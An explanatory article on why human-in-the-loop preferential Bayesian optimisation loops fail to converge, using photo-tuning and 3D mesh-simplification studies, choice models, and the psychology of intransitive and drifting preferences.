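# Why human-AI feedback loops fail to converge: inconsistent preferences and judgements shaped by machine outputs

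## How a machine learns from repeated human choices, and what it means to converge

A human-AI feedback loop is a cycle in which a machine produces outputs, a person judges them, and the judgements determine the next outputs. Researchers build such loops for tasks where most people can recognise a good result but nobody can write down what one looks like, such as choosing the look of a simulated material, the motion of an animated figure, or the colours of a photograph. Design Galleries, an early interface of this kind from 1997, let users pick from a range of computer-generated variations. Its creators assumed that the process would end in a result the user wanted, as *The Human in the Infinite Loop* (Ou, Buschek and colleagues, 2022) observes.

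Human-AI feedback loops often fail to settle, or settle on a poor result. Ou and colleagues attribute the failures they saw to two causes. People's judgements are inconsistent, and the outputs a person has already seen change how that person judges later ones. How much harm each cause does depends on how the machine learns from people's choices.

### One round of the loop

Tuning a photograph is an everyday example. In *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences*, Li, Liao and Holz (2025) count 10 to 15 common settings that affect how an image looks, including exposure, saturation, hue and sharpness. Ten settings with ten levels each give ten billion combinations, which would take more than 300 years to view at one per second. Most people therefore pick a ready-made filter, and even professionals tend to stop at "good enough".

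In a feedback loop, the machine searches for options and the person judges them. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, built a loop with five settings (brightness, contrast, saturation, colour temperature and tint), each a number between 0 and 1. Together, these five numbers are the parameters, p. A round runs as follows.

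1. The optimiser, the program that conducts the search, selects one or more sets of parameters.
2. An image program M applies each set to the photograph. The results M(p) are the variants.
3. The person looks at the variants and picks, ranks or rates them.
4. The optimiser updates its estimate of how much the person would like every possible setting, including the great majority that the person has never seen.
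5. From the new estimate it computes which sets to try next.

In the first four rounds of that study, the optimiser had no useful estimate, so it spread its proposals almost evenly over the possible settings. From the fifth round on, it used its estimate to choose proposals, and participants could stop whenever they were satisfied. The task lasted at most 20 rounds.

The aim of the whole exercise fits on one line:

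p* = argmax h(M(p)), over all parameter sets p

Here h is the rating the person would give to an output, and p* is the set of parameters whose output would get the highest rating. The machine can compute M as often as needed, but it has no formula for h and can only learn a value of h by showing the person an output and waiting for a rating. Every evaluation therefore takes the person's time, and the early ones are mostly wasted. Liao, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models*, call this the cold-start problem. Without prior knowledge, the optimiser has to try more or less random designs, and the person has to rate them. In a study by Li and colleagues, participants reached the look they wanted in 5.86 rounds on average when the system had preference data from earlier users who had aimed at the same mood, compared with 9.54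 rounds without it.

The phrase "human in the loop" is also used more broadly, often for systems that contain no loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that the decision systems now in use have no path that carries a person's judgement back to the model. A loan officer who overrides a credit score changes the decision on one loan but not the scoring model, so there is no learning process that could converge. Wilson and colleagues accept the word "loop" for remotely supervised robots, which send sensor readings to a person and receive instructions back, and for interactive machine learning, where a person's feedback helps the machine improve its later decisions. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, object to the label for a different reason, which is that in several of the systems that carry it, the person is in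 charge and the AI assists.

### Estimating a utility that nobody can observe

The standard method for such loops is preferential Bayesian optimisation, which González, Dai and colleagues named and set out as a general framework in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017). It assumes the person has a utility function f, which gives every possible output a number for how much they want it. Nobody observes f, so the method infers it from comparisons and uses the estimate to choose the next variants. This requires a model of what f might look like, a model of how f produces choices, and a rule for what to show next.

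For the first, most systems use a Gaussian process. Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, suggest thinking of it as a function that returns a mean and a variance at each point instead of a single value: a best guess about the utility there, and a statement of how unsure that guess is. What ties the points together is a kernel, a formula for how strongly the utilities of two settings should resemble each other. A common choice is

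k(p, q) = exp(−½ · distance(p, q)²)

which equals 1 for identical settings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Suppose, for simplicity, that the person could report a utility directly, that the starting guess is 0 everywhere with variance 1, and that one version of the photograph turns out to have utility 1. For a setting one unit of distance away, k is 0.61. The best guess there rises to 0.61 and the variance drops to 1 − 0.61², or about 0.63. Three units away k is 0.01, so the guess stays near 0 and the variance near 1. One answer has said a lot about similar pictures and next to nothing about different ones.

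People choosing between photographs do not report utilities, though, so the method needs a link between f and a choice. The older of the two usual links comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each time the person looks at a variant, the impression it makes equals its utility plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The person picks whichever impression is stronger. The difference between two such errors has standard deviation √2·σ, and it follows that

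P(person picks a over b) = Φ( (f(a) − f(b)) / (√2·σ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the probit model. The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(person picks a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(a) − f(b))))

The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models give similar probabilities. With σ = 1, a utility gap of 1 gives the better variant a 76% chance of being chosen under Thurstone and 73% under Bradley-Terry. A gap of 3 gives 98% and 95%, and a gap of zero gives 50% under both. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) switches between the models by changing a single function. Bradley-Terry's logistic form also extends easily to a gallery of several variants, where the chance of picking variant i is exp(f(i)) divided by the sum of exp(f(j)) over all variants on display. For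 example, a variant with utility 1 shown beside three with utility 0 is chosen 48% of the time.

Bayes' rule then combines the two models. After a series of choices, each of some a over some b,

P(f | choices) ∝ P(f) × P(first choice | f) × P(second choice | f) × …

The model gives more weight to utility functions under which the person's choices were likely, and less to the others. When someone picks a warm version of the portrait over a cool one, the estimated utility rises for the warm version and, through the kernel, for similar versions. The calculation has no exact solution, so software approximates it.

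The last step is to choose which variants to show in the next round. Showing only variants close to the current favourite (exploitation) risks missing something much better elsewhere, while showing only unfamiliar ones (exploration) makes no use of what the choices have revealed. A popular compromise is expected improvement. If f* is the best utility found so far, the rule selects the setting p with the largest average value of max(f(p) − f*, 0), taken over the optimiser's uncertainty about f(p). Suppose f* = 1 and there are two candidates. A slight variation on the favourite has an estimated utility of 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an unexplored setting has an estimate of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 1. The expected improvement is about 0.11 for the first and 0.31 for the second, so the person sees the second next, although it is more likely than not to be worse than the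 current favourite. A participant may therefore complain that the machine has gone backwards when the rule is working as intended.

González and colleagues warn that rules of the expected-improvement type tend to stay close to the current favourite. They also describe a problem with always choosing the comparison whose outcome is most uncertain. If two variants have nearly the same utility, the outcome stays close to a coin toss however often the person compares them, so the optimiser can keep repeating that comparison indefinitely. They instead use the model's uncertainty about the probability that the person will prefer one variant, which shrinks as answers come in even if the person's choices remain unpredictable.

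Brochu and colleagues give conditions under which Bayesian optimisation provably reaches the best setting in the long run. The main ones are that the function is continuous, that the selection rule approximately minimises the expected shortfall, and that uncertainty at a point vanishes only as observations close in on it. Guaranteeing a result in a fixed number of steps is harder. To come within ε of the best value of a function whose slope never exceeds C, with d settings between 0 and 1, a search needs (C/2ε)^d evaluations in the worst case. For five photo settings, with C = 1 and ε = 0.05, that makes 100,000. Rajagopalan and colleagues assume about 50 questions per person. The search therefore depends on the model being roughly right about the person, because there will never be enough answers to correct it if it is wrong.

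### Why comparisons came to be preferred to ratings

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have people rate each picture, for example from 0 to 100. The preference for comparisons rests on a finding in psychology, usually credited to Thurstone's 1927 work, that people are better at telling two things apart than at placing one thing on a scale. Li and colleagues list three problems with ratings: people find it hard to turn a liking into a number, different people use the same scale differently, and whatever someone has just seen biases the next score. A 70 in round two may therefore not mean the same as a 70 in round twelve. Ratings also yield only one data point per picture, whereas picking one picture from a gallery of four shows that it beats each of the other three, and ranking all four settles six pairs.

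A single pair gives only one yes-or-no answer, so the field has gradually moved from pairs towards galleries and rankings. For the same reason, Rajagopalan and colleagues let the user mark any number of images in a set.

In an interface study written in 2022 and published in 2026, Ou and colleagues tested the claim with 360 participants, some of whom enhanced photographs while others steered the automatic summary of a news article. In both tasks, people who rated one result at a time went through significantly more rounds than people who chose between two. Satisfaction with the summaries averaged 63.75 out of 100 with pairs and 57.02 with single ratings, but this difference was not significant. Ratings and pairs also ran on different optimisers, which leaves some doubt about what caused the differences, although the researchers had compared the optimisers in simulation. On this evidence,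 comparisons save effort, but it is much less certain that they lead to better results.

Comparisons can show that one version beats the rest, but not whether any version is good. In the formulas above, choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so adding 10 to the utility of every possible picture leaves them unchanged. An interface therefore has a fair reason to include a separate "I'm satisfied" button, as the one in the photo study did.

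### What the model assumes about the person

All of this depends on strong assumptions about the person making the choices. Most of these assumptions go unnoticed in use because they are built into the notation.

- There is one utility function. Someone who wants the portrait to be flattering and also faithful, and who has not decided how much of one to give up for the other, has at least two.
- It is stable. The symbol f carries no date, so a choice from round two counts for as much as a choice from round fifteen.
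- Preferences are transitive: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, then the person prefers A to C. Numbers on a line cannot be arranged in any other way.
- They are also complete, which means that for any two pictures the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. The model returns a probability for every pair, and it has no means of telling "these are equally good" from "I have no view on which is better". Both come out at 50%.
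- Errors are independent. The multiplication in Bayes' rule is legitimate only if a slip in one round has no bearing on a slip in the next.
- What the person has seen does not matter. The value f(a) depends on picture a alone, not on the picture beside it or on the ones from five minutes ago.

The people who designed these methods expected inconsistent answers. González and colleagues wrote that human preferences "are often unclear and may conflict", so they modelled choice as probabilistic. The model can therefore accommodate a contradictory answer, but only as noise, meaning variation without a pattern. Such noise slows a loop down but does not mislead it in the long run. Contradictions that follow a pattern can mislead it, and the formulas do not distinguish them from noise.

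Later work has not relaxed the assumptions much either. Ou and colleagues tabulated nine optimisation methods and found one that allowed for indifference and none that allowed for an incomplete preference. The interface in their own experiment had an "I don't know" option, but in the comparison-based versions they had to discard those answers because the optimiser could not handle them. In their earlier study of a loop for simplifying 3D models, they argue that most of these assumptions fail in practice, because artists' judgements depended on context and time, and artists sometimes changed their goals midway.

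### Four things called convergence

Writers on these systems use "converge" for at least four events.

The first sense of convergence is that the process stops, because the user closes the window or the process reaches a limit. A designer can guarantee this by setting a cap, but we learn almost nothing else from the fact that it stopped.

Convergence can also mean that the parameters settle. Successive rounds propose nearly the same settings, and the estimated best setting stops moving. This is convergence in the strict sense. The loop has reached a stable point, which further rounds leave unchanged whether it is good or bad.

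The person may also be satisfied, which is what users care about and what the questionnaire at the end of a study usually records. Finally, the result may be good by some outside measure, such as the verdict of people who took no part or a comparison with a known correct answer. Rajagopalan and colleagues could use such a measure for an image generator because each participant began by picking a target image. Thirty outside volunteers then judged which method's final image came closest to the target. Someone tuning a holiday photograph has no target image to compare it with, and for many uses of these loops the outside measure is the hardest of the four to obtain.

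These events do not always occur together in real data. In the summarisation half of the interface study, ratings rose over the rounds and the summaries grew shorter, as the task required, but three standard measures of overlap with a human-written summary (ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BLEU) did not change significantly. This may still be consistent with success, since the task aimed to cut length while keeping the content steady, and overlap with a single reference text is a crude measure of quality. However, the researchers would call a loop successful if at least one of their measures improved, which is an easy standard to meet.

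*Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques* (2022) compared novice designers who followed an optimiser with novices who worked on their own. The optimiser-led group found better designs with less mental effort, but felt less creative and less in control.

A session that ends without complaint is weak evidence that it went well. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that in 79% of the cases where the AI had failed, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. This finding may not apply to photo galleries, and a person who has to press a button marked "I'm satisfied" gives at least some explicit feedback. Still, a developer who counts the sessions that ended without complaint learns how often users stopped, but not whether they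 were satisfied.

To put all four together, suppose someone is tuning a portrait. The first four versions are cold and bluish, and she picks the least cold. The next ones are warmer, which she likes after the cold ones, so she keeps picking the warmest. By round nine the colour temperature stays between 0.80 and 0.82, the versions are hard to tell apart, and she presses the button. The process has stopped, the parameters have settled and she is satisfied. The next morning, on another screen, the faces look orange, and four of the five friends she asks prefer the original. When she tries again, the loop reaches its limit of 20 rounds with the temperature still swinging between 0.3 and 0.7. She gives up in annoyance and keeps the last version she chose, which her friends think is the best of them all.

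## Two studies of a 3D-modelling loop that often failed

Ou and colleagues built their loop to spare an industrial partner's 3D artists a tedious job, and they expected it to converge quickly. Two of the artists used it for three months, and most of its searches ended without a model they would accept. The researchers then brought 20 people into a laboratory to see whether the loop would fail there too, and it failed in about half of the sessions.

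### Fewer polygons, same appearance

A 3D model is a mesh, a surface made of flat polygons, mostly triangles and quadrilaterals. More polygons allow finer detail but make the model slower to display, so the artist has to remove as many as possible while keeping the overall appearance. Some of the partner's models had hundreds of parts and millions of polygons, and processing them usually took days or weeks of manual work.

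Software can simplify a mesh in two ways. Local methods delete points and edges greedily, which is fast but goes wrong on some shapes. Global methods build a new mesh, which takes far more computation but gives a better result. The software in the loop combined the two and had nine parameters. *The Intelligence in the Loop* (Ou, 2023) lists the five parameters of a later version: how much to simplify, and how strongly to preserve borders, hard edges, sharp features and four-sided polygons.

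No setting preserves every geometric property, so someone has to decide what to sacrifice. Artists consider the model's appearance, how the edges run across its surface, which they check in a wireframe view, and whether the shape has kept its volume. These qualities call for judgement as well as measurement, so the researchers preferred to ask a person rather than automate the task fully.

In each round, the server took between seconds and minutes to produce four variants of the model. The artist could enlarge each one, switch on the wireframe, and rate it from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), or give it a 0 if its geometry was too faulty to consider. The software then turned the ratings into comparisons. For example, if variants A, B, C and D receive 3, 4, 5 and 1, the software records six comparisons: B beats A, C beats both A and B, and all three beat D. The optimiser used these comparisons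 to choose the next four variants through preferential Bayesian optimisation.

This conversion keeps the order of the ratings but discards how high they were, so a round of four excellent variants can produce the same comparisons as a round of four terrible ones. All six comparisons were between variants from the same round, so they didn't directly show whether round five was better than round two. The optimiser had to estimate that from the similarity between their settings.

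### Three months at work and 200 sessions in the lab

One artist had more than three years of experience in the 3D industry and the other had more than eight. They used the loop almost daily and could inspect the variants in other software before rating them. A session ended when the artist was satisfied or reset it. Over the three months they completed 549 sessions, about 4.5 per artist per working day. In 415 of these, the artist stopped in the first round without asking for any optimisation. The other 134 sessions lasted 4.1 rounds on average and 23 at most, and only 16 of them (11.9%) ended with a satisfactory model.

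The 11.9% leaves out the 415 short sessions, and the published figures do not show how many of these succeeded. An artist might have stopped early because one of the first four variants was good or because all four were useless. If all 415 ended well, the artists were satisfied in 79% of all sessions, and if none did, in 3%. The researchers had tuned the starting parameters in pilot tests with the partner, so some of the first variants were probably good enough. In that case the 134 longer sessions were the harder jobs, and 11.9% measures how often the loop succeeded on those, not how useful the tool was overall.

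The laboratory study had 20 participants. Four had worked in 3D modelling for more than a year, and the rest had no experience. Each simplified five models (a monkey, a teapot, a rose, a cow and a pumpkin), once with the wireframe displayed and once without, in an order designed to balance out practice and fatigue. Participants could stop as soon as they were satisfied, and the software ended any session that reached the eleventh round. The 200 sessions lasted 5.1 rounds on average, and 97 of them (48.5%) ended satisfactorily.

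The lab models were simpler than the artists' customer projects, which may explain part of the gap between 11.9% and 48.5%. Ou and colleagues conclude that the lab participants were also easier to satisfy. Half of the variants that the artists rated excellent had lost at least 81% of their polygons, compared with 67% in the lab.

### Ratings that did not rise

If the loop had worked as intended, ratings would have been low and widely scattered in early rounds, and high and close together in later ones. The researchers tested for this pattern in the 79 lab sessions that lasted at least four rounds. They first ran an augmented Dickey-Fuller test, which classed the ratings in 36 sessions as stationary, meaning that they fluctuated around a fixed level. They then applied a Mann-Kendall test to the other 43 sessions. This test compares every pair of rounds and counts how often the later one has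 the higher value. Mean ratings rose significantly in four sessions, and the scatter of the ratings shrank significantly in one.

The optimiser's own estimate of the best reduction did no better, rising in three sessions and falling in six. Ou and colleagues conclude that neither the person's ratings nor the machine's proposals improved over the rounds.

The artists' ratings were not random, however, as they tended to be higher for models with fewer polygons. The link was statistically significant but very weak (a Kendall correlation of 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and there was no link in the lab data. A weak link is expected when people also judge appearance, which suffers as polygons are removed. In their conference talk, Ou and colleagues said the optimisation had "partially" worked.

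### Two identical heads, a cylinder and a wheel

The researchers went back to the two artists with some of the ratings that looked inconsistent and asked about them case by case.

The first was a model of a head. The artist had rated its four variants 5, 3, 4 and 1 in the same round, but the last two were identical. No utility function for the outputs can fit these ratings, because the variant rated 3 would have to be both worse and better than the duplicated head. The optimiser may not have detected the contradiction, though, because it assigns utilities to parameter settings. If two different settings happened to produce the same head, it could record one setting as good and the other as bad, and then avoid a region that was as good as its neighbour.

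The artist said his ratings depended strongly on what he had seen before, and that he tended to call one model in each round terrible. He also sometimes changed his goal partway through, for instance towards better visual quality and less reduction, and then stopped giving high scores.

The second case was a cylinder with a piece cut out by a sphere. Two of its variants were nearly identical, but the one with fewer polygons and better symmetry had received a 3 and the other a 4. The artist said the higher-rated variant handled the difficult inner edges better. The researchers disagreed, because both had similar defects there. This is weaker evidence of a mistake than the duplicated head, because the artist gave a professional reason for the choice. The artist's judgement is supposed to define quality, which is why the loop exists.

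The third was a wheel whose four variants had all received a 5. One had faulty geometry at the back and should have received a 0, but the software displayed the wheels from the front and the artist did not turn this one round. His preferences were consistent here, since he would have rejected the wheel had he seen the fault. A different camera angle might have prevented the error. The optimiser could not detect the error, so it treated the settings behind the faulty wheel as equal to those behind the other three.

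The researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency, so the interviews show that such errors occur but not how often. Counting the near-identical variants across the whole log and comparing their ratings would give a rate.

### The researchers' explanations

Ou and colleagues attribute the failures to both human and machine weaknesses. The human ones include three mental shortcuts: anchoring (letting something seen earlier pull a later judgement), availability (relying on whatever example comes to mind first) and representativeness (judging a thing by its resemblance to another). They add loss aversion and the related endowment effect, which make people cling to what they already have, so an artist who has seen a good mesh may reject new ones too readily. One artist did describe the frustration of getting more flawed models after a partly good one. They also suggest diminishing returns,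 since someone who has seen several good meshes may no longer notice small improvements. On the machine side, the optimiser was designed on the assumption that the person had a stable preference and a view on every pair. The researchers proposed interface changes to address these weaknesses but left testing them to later work.

### What the evidence can support

The 2022 paper claims only correlation, not causation, but still argues that the failures likely began with human error because the optimiser started every session from the same assumptions. This argument is not convincing, because although identical assumptions cannot explain why one session succeeded and another failed, they could have been equally unsuitable for all of them.

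The optimiser had little data. An average lab session ran for 5.1 rounds of four variants, or about 20 meshes. The worst-case formula that gave 100,000 evaluations for five photo settings gives a billion for nine parameters. Real utilities are smoother than the worst case, but 20 ranked meshes cannot determine even a simple quadratic utility function of nine parameters. Such a function has 54 coefficients that affect comparisons: nine slopes, nine curvatures and 36 interactions between pairs of parameters.

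The optimiser made up for the missing data by assuming that similar settings give similar results. Its kernel had a length scale of 2. If each parameter ran from 0 to 1, as in the later version of the software, moving one parameter from its minimum to its maximum still left a correlation of 0.83 between the two utilities. Under that assumption, each rating is highly informative about the whole space, and 20 may be enough to find a good region. But mesh reduction may not be so smooth. A slightly more aggressive setting could tear a hole in the surface and drop the rating from 4 to 0. The kernel also treated a step in any of the nine parameters as equally important, but the number of polygons and the treatment of borders are unlikely to matter equally.

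So a perfectly consistent judge might have failed too. Short searches can succeed on other tasks, as in the photo study by Li, Liao and Holz, where fewer than ten rounds were enough on average. Ou and colleagues could have checked whether a short search can succeed on this task by replacing the person with a program that rates meshes by a fixed formula, with adjustable amounts of error. If the search had found good meshes in five rounds with error-free ratings, but failed to find them as errors increased, human inconsistency would have become a much stronger explanation. They suggest simulated users as future work.

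The trend tests are also weaker than they appear. Four rounds can be ranked in 24 different orders, so if there is no trend, a steady rise or a steady fall will occur by chance in 2 cases out of 24, or 8.3%. A two-sided Mann-Kendall test at the usual 5% level therefore cannot detect an improvement in a four-round session, even if every round was better than the one before. With five rounds, it can detect an improvement only if the rise is unbroken. The Dickey-Fuller test is also weak with so few points. It starts from the assumption that the series wanders and often fails to reject it, so the 43 remaining sessions may still have had a fixed level that the test did not detect. A fixed level is not necessarily a bad sign either, because a person who likes the variants from the first round onwards also produces a stationary series.

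The mean rating of a round can also understate progress, because exploratory variants pull it down even when the best variant is improving. One of the two artists called one model in every round terrible, which held the mean down whatever the machine produced. The highest rating in each round, or a comparison of the first and last favourites by someone who took no part, would have been more informative. The tests also left out the 121 lab sessions that ended within three rounds, so they missed everyone who was satisfied quickly.

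The limit of 11 rounds can explain only a minority of the failures. A session that the software cut off might have succeeded in the twelfth round, so counting it as a failure is harsh. But with an average of 5.1 rounds and a standard deviation of 2.9, at most about 40 of the 200 sessions can have reached round 11, so more than 60 of the 103 unsatisfactory sessions must have ended earlier. At least 24 of the 103 lasted no more than three rounds, because only 79 of the 200 sessions went on longer. Presumably these participants gave up, as the artists could by resetting a session. Most of the recorded failures are therefore short searches that somebody abandoned. Ou and colleagues warn that in the worst case a person might be stuck in an endless loop, but the longest session in either study had 23 rounds, and nobody knows what the abandoned sessions would have produced if they had continued.

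Both studies also lack a comparison with random proposals. If people had been satisfied just as often with variants chosen at random, the optimiser would have contributed nothing to the 97 successes in the lab. If they had been satisfied less often, the loop was learning something useful despite the inconsistent ratings, and "failure" would be too strong a word for a method that helped but not enough. The researchers left this comparison out of the field study because they had only two users and did not want to confuse them by silently changing how the system behaved, which was a reasonable decision for a tool in daily use.

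The logs and interviews still support the narrower conclusion that people working seriously with a preference loop sometimes give answers that no single utility function can reproduce, and that they abandon many of their searches. Neither study shows that the contradictory answers caused people to abandon those searches.

### Expertise and dissatisfaction

A study from the following year gives some reason to look for another cause. In *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality*, Ou, Mayer and Butz asked 60 people to shorten news articles, enhance photographs or simplify 3D models, with 20 people on each task. They again displayed four variants per round, but participants now sorted them into boxes labelled from "terrible" to "excellent", plus one for "I don't know". Sessions followed the schedule of the researchers' photo-tuning loop, with a limit of 20 rounds.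 The researchers expected people with more expertise to get better results and be more satisfied with them.

Satisfaction, by contrast, fell significantly as expertise rose across the three tasks. Measured quality barely differed between novices and experienced participants. In the 3D task, the experienced group did better on only one of five measures, the distance between the simplified surface and the original. By the paper's interpretation of its results, experienced participants took significantly longer than novices to settle on an answer when summarising text. They took less time in the other two tasks. The finding that they went through more rounds comes only from the photo task.

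The "experienced" participants were experienced only relative to the others. The researchers divided each task's participants into three groups based on how they described their own skill, how many months they had worked in the field and how recently. Among the 20 people who simplified 3D models, 12 had no work experience in the field and the other eight had less than a year. None had nearly as much experience as the two artists in the 2022 study. Each group had only six or seven people, so finding no difference between the groups is weak evidence that novices perform as well as experts.

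A statistical model of the larger pool of data, covering all three tasks, found that ratings rose by 0.002 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. This rise was statistically significant but amounts to only 0.04 over 20 rounds, and the optimiser's estimate of the participants' utility did not rise significantly. Too little data cannot explain such a small improvement, though it might explain the results of the 2022 trend tests. Exploratory variants and the habit of rating within a round could still be hiding some of the progress.

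Experienced participants were the least satisfied, even though the optimiser arrived at slightly higher utility estimates from their rankings, which Ou and colleagues interpret as a sign that they ranked more consistently. This fits poorly with the idea that inconsistent judgements are the main source of dissatisfaction, because the most consistent participants should then have been the most satisfied.

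The researchers instead suggest that experienced people judge by more criteria than the machine can meet. Novices are satisfied once the obvious faults are gone, but experts keep finding others that no combination of parameters will remove. On this account, some of the artists in 2022 rejected mesh after mesh because the software could not produce one they would accept, so neither more consistent ratings nor more rounds would have helped. Letting artists browse several hundred meshes from across the parameter space would be one way to test this. If they accepted none of them, the problem would be the polygon reducer, and if they quickly found one they liked, it would be the search.

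Both explanations could be partly right. Ou and colleagues note that an expert may change objectives during a session, and that an optimiser needs many more rounds when answers are noisy. Someone with high standards and little time would have both problems.

The 2023 paper also considers replacing the person with a generator of random choices. It argues that even random feedback would eventually lead to a good result if the number of rounds were unlimited. The researchers did not run such a generator. Running one for 20 rounds would have given them a first measure of how much the participants' choices contributed.

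## Contradictory, undecided and changing preferences

Suppose someone tuning a portrait picks a warm version over a neutral one, and the neutral one over a cool one. Every utility function that fits these answers ranks warm above cool. In round eight, the loop shows her the warm and cool versions together, and she picks the cool one. This reversal could have any of four causes.

| Cause | What happened | What she would answer if asked again |
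|---|---|---|
| Noise | She prefers warm but misjudged it this time | Usually warm |
| Cycle | She prefers warm to neutral, neutral to cool, and cool to warm | Cool, with her two earlier answers unchanged |
| Incomplete preference | She has no view on warm against cool, but the interface required a choice | Either |
| Preference drift | She wanted a warm portrait earlier and now wants a cool one | Cool, with her two earlier answers reversed as well |

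The optimiser receives the same record, "cool beat warm", in each case. As Ou and colleagues point out, researchers often assume that a reversed choice is noise without examining it from the person's perspective. Repeating all three questions would help identify the cause, but would take three rounds of a session that may last only ten or twenty. Even then, one repetition cannot show whether the person slipped or had no preference.

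### Small differences need many comparisons

Under the Thurstone model, a judge has a 76% chance of picking the better of two variants when they differ by 1 standard deviation of judgement noise, 64% when they differ by 0.5, and 53%, barely better than chance, when they differ by 0.1.

Repeating the comparison and taking the majority answer reduces the risk of error. If P is the chance that a single answer is right, the majority is right 95% of the time after about

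n ≈ 1.645² × P(1 − P) / (P − ½)²

comparisons, where 1.645 is the point on the normal curve with 5% of the area beyond it. This comes to roughly 7 comparisons for a gap of 1, 33 for a gap of 0.5 and 850 for a gap of 0.1. For a small gap d the formula reduces to about 8.5/d², so halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons. A search therefore becomes more expensive as it approaches the best result, because the remaining candidates differ less and less.

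Nobody will compare the same two photographs 850 times, and a good optimiser does not need them to, because it can use the kernel to combine evidence from many different pairs. A version that is 0.1 standard deviations worse than the best is also nearly as good, so ordinary noise near the end of a search wastes time more than it harms the result.

An early slip can do more damage if the optimiser underestimates the noise. Suppose it rates warm two units above cool. With σ = 1, the model gives a choice of cool a probability of about 8%, so one such choice is unremarkable. With σ = 0.5, the probability is only 0.2%, and fitting that choice shrinks the gap a good deal. In a session of five or six rounds, a single careless click could send the search to the wrong region.

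Asking the same person the same question twice shows roughly how noisy their answers are. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites two older measurements. When pathologists assessed the same biopsy at different times, their assessments correlated at only 0.61. When experts estimated more than once how long the same software task would take, their estimates varied by 71%.

If, as in the Thurstone model, each assessment is the true severity plus an independent error, the pathologists' correlation of 0.61 means that error accounts for 39% of the variance in their assessments. The error then has a standard deviation 0.8 times that of the true severities. A pathologist who separately judged two biopsies whose true severities differed by one standard deviation would put them in the right order about 81% of the time.

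These experts were judging one case at a time, on questions with a correct answer. Choosing between two photographs side by side may be easier, but judgements of taste have fewer fixed criteria than diagnoses do. Low agreement between two sittings may also reflect a change in people's standards rather than noise.

### A person who prefers whatever wins on two criteria

More answers eventually overcome noise, but they cannot overcome a cycle. Suppose the woman with the portrait cares equally about skin tone, sharpness and atmosphere, and ranks three versions as follows, from best to worst:

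- skin tone: A, B, C
- sharpness: B, C, A
- atmosphere: C, A, B

She prefers whichever version is better on two of the three criteria. She therefore prefers A to B for its skin tone and atmosphere, B to C for its skin tone and sharpness, and C to A for its sharpness and atmosphere. She makes all three choices deliberately and would make the same ones tomorrow.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of her three answers is

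P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A)

The three utility gaps behind these probabilities, f(A) − f(B), f(B) − f(C) and f(C) − f(A), always add up to zero, so raising one lowers the sum of the other two. The product of the probabilities is largest when all three gaps are zero, which makes the best-fitting utilities equal. The model then assigns each answer a probability of 50% and the full set a probability of 1/8, although she gives the same three answers every time. If she repeats them a hundred times, the utilities stay equal and the model's uncertainty about them shrinks. The model then confidently estimates that she is indifferent, even though she has a firm preference in every pair.

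A simple loop that keeps the winner of each comparison and brings in a challenger would never settle, because A replaces B, C replaces A, B replaces C, and the sequence starts again. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, note that such successive comparisons go on forever even with only a few options. Discarding each loser ends the process, but the order of the comparisons then decides the outcome. If the loop shows A and C first, C wins and then loses to B. Starting with a different pair produces a different winner.

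Preferential Bayesian optimisation is less erratic because it keeps the old answers. However, the option it ranks first among the three can still depend on which pair it happened to show most often. For example, if it has shown A against B twice and each of the other pairs once, A ranks first with two wins and one loss.

Software can also force an order onto such answers. *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995) derives a ranking by treating the less important choice in a cycle as an error and reversing it. This is sensible when one of the choices was half-hearted, but if all of them are equally firm, there is no good reason to reverse one rather than another.

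If A, B and C are all good portraits, the cycle wastes some rounds but does little other harm. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) uses job applicants to illustrate a different rule, which can lead to a much worse result. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that the tests are unreliable, so he ignores differences of up to three IQ points and chooses the more experienced applicant. With Bar-Hillel and Margalit's numbers, an applicant with an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience beats one with 117 and three years, who beats one with 120 and none. But the last applicant beats the first, because a difference of five points is too large to ignore.

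Suppose someone judges photographs in this way, ignoring small losses of sharpness and picking the nicer colours. If each round offers a picture with slightly better colours but three points less sharpness on a 100-point scale, she accepts it every time and has lost 30 points after ten rounds. She would reject the final picture at once if she saw it beside the first, but she never makes that comparison in a loop that records comparisons only within a round, as the 3D-modelling loop did.

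### May and Tversky look for cycles

May (1954) ran the first well-known experiment on such cycles, reported in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. One was very intelligent, plain and well off. Another was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. The third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. As in the portrait example, each candidate beat one of the others on two of the three criteria.

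Seventeen students (27%) gave cyclical answers. That share alone is not evidence of cyclical preferences, because tossing a coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time. But there are two possible cycles, and all 17 students gave the one that majority rule predicts. If both directions had been equally likely, the chance of that would have been 1 in 131,072. May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot represent people's preferences even approximately. That is a strong conclusion, given that the other 45 students ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them from most to least intelligent.

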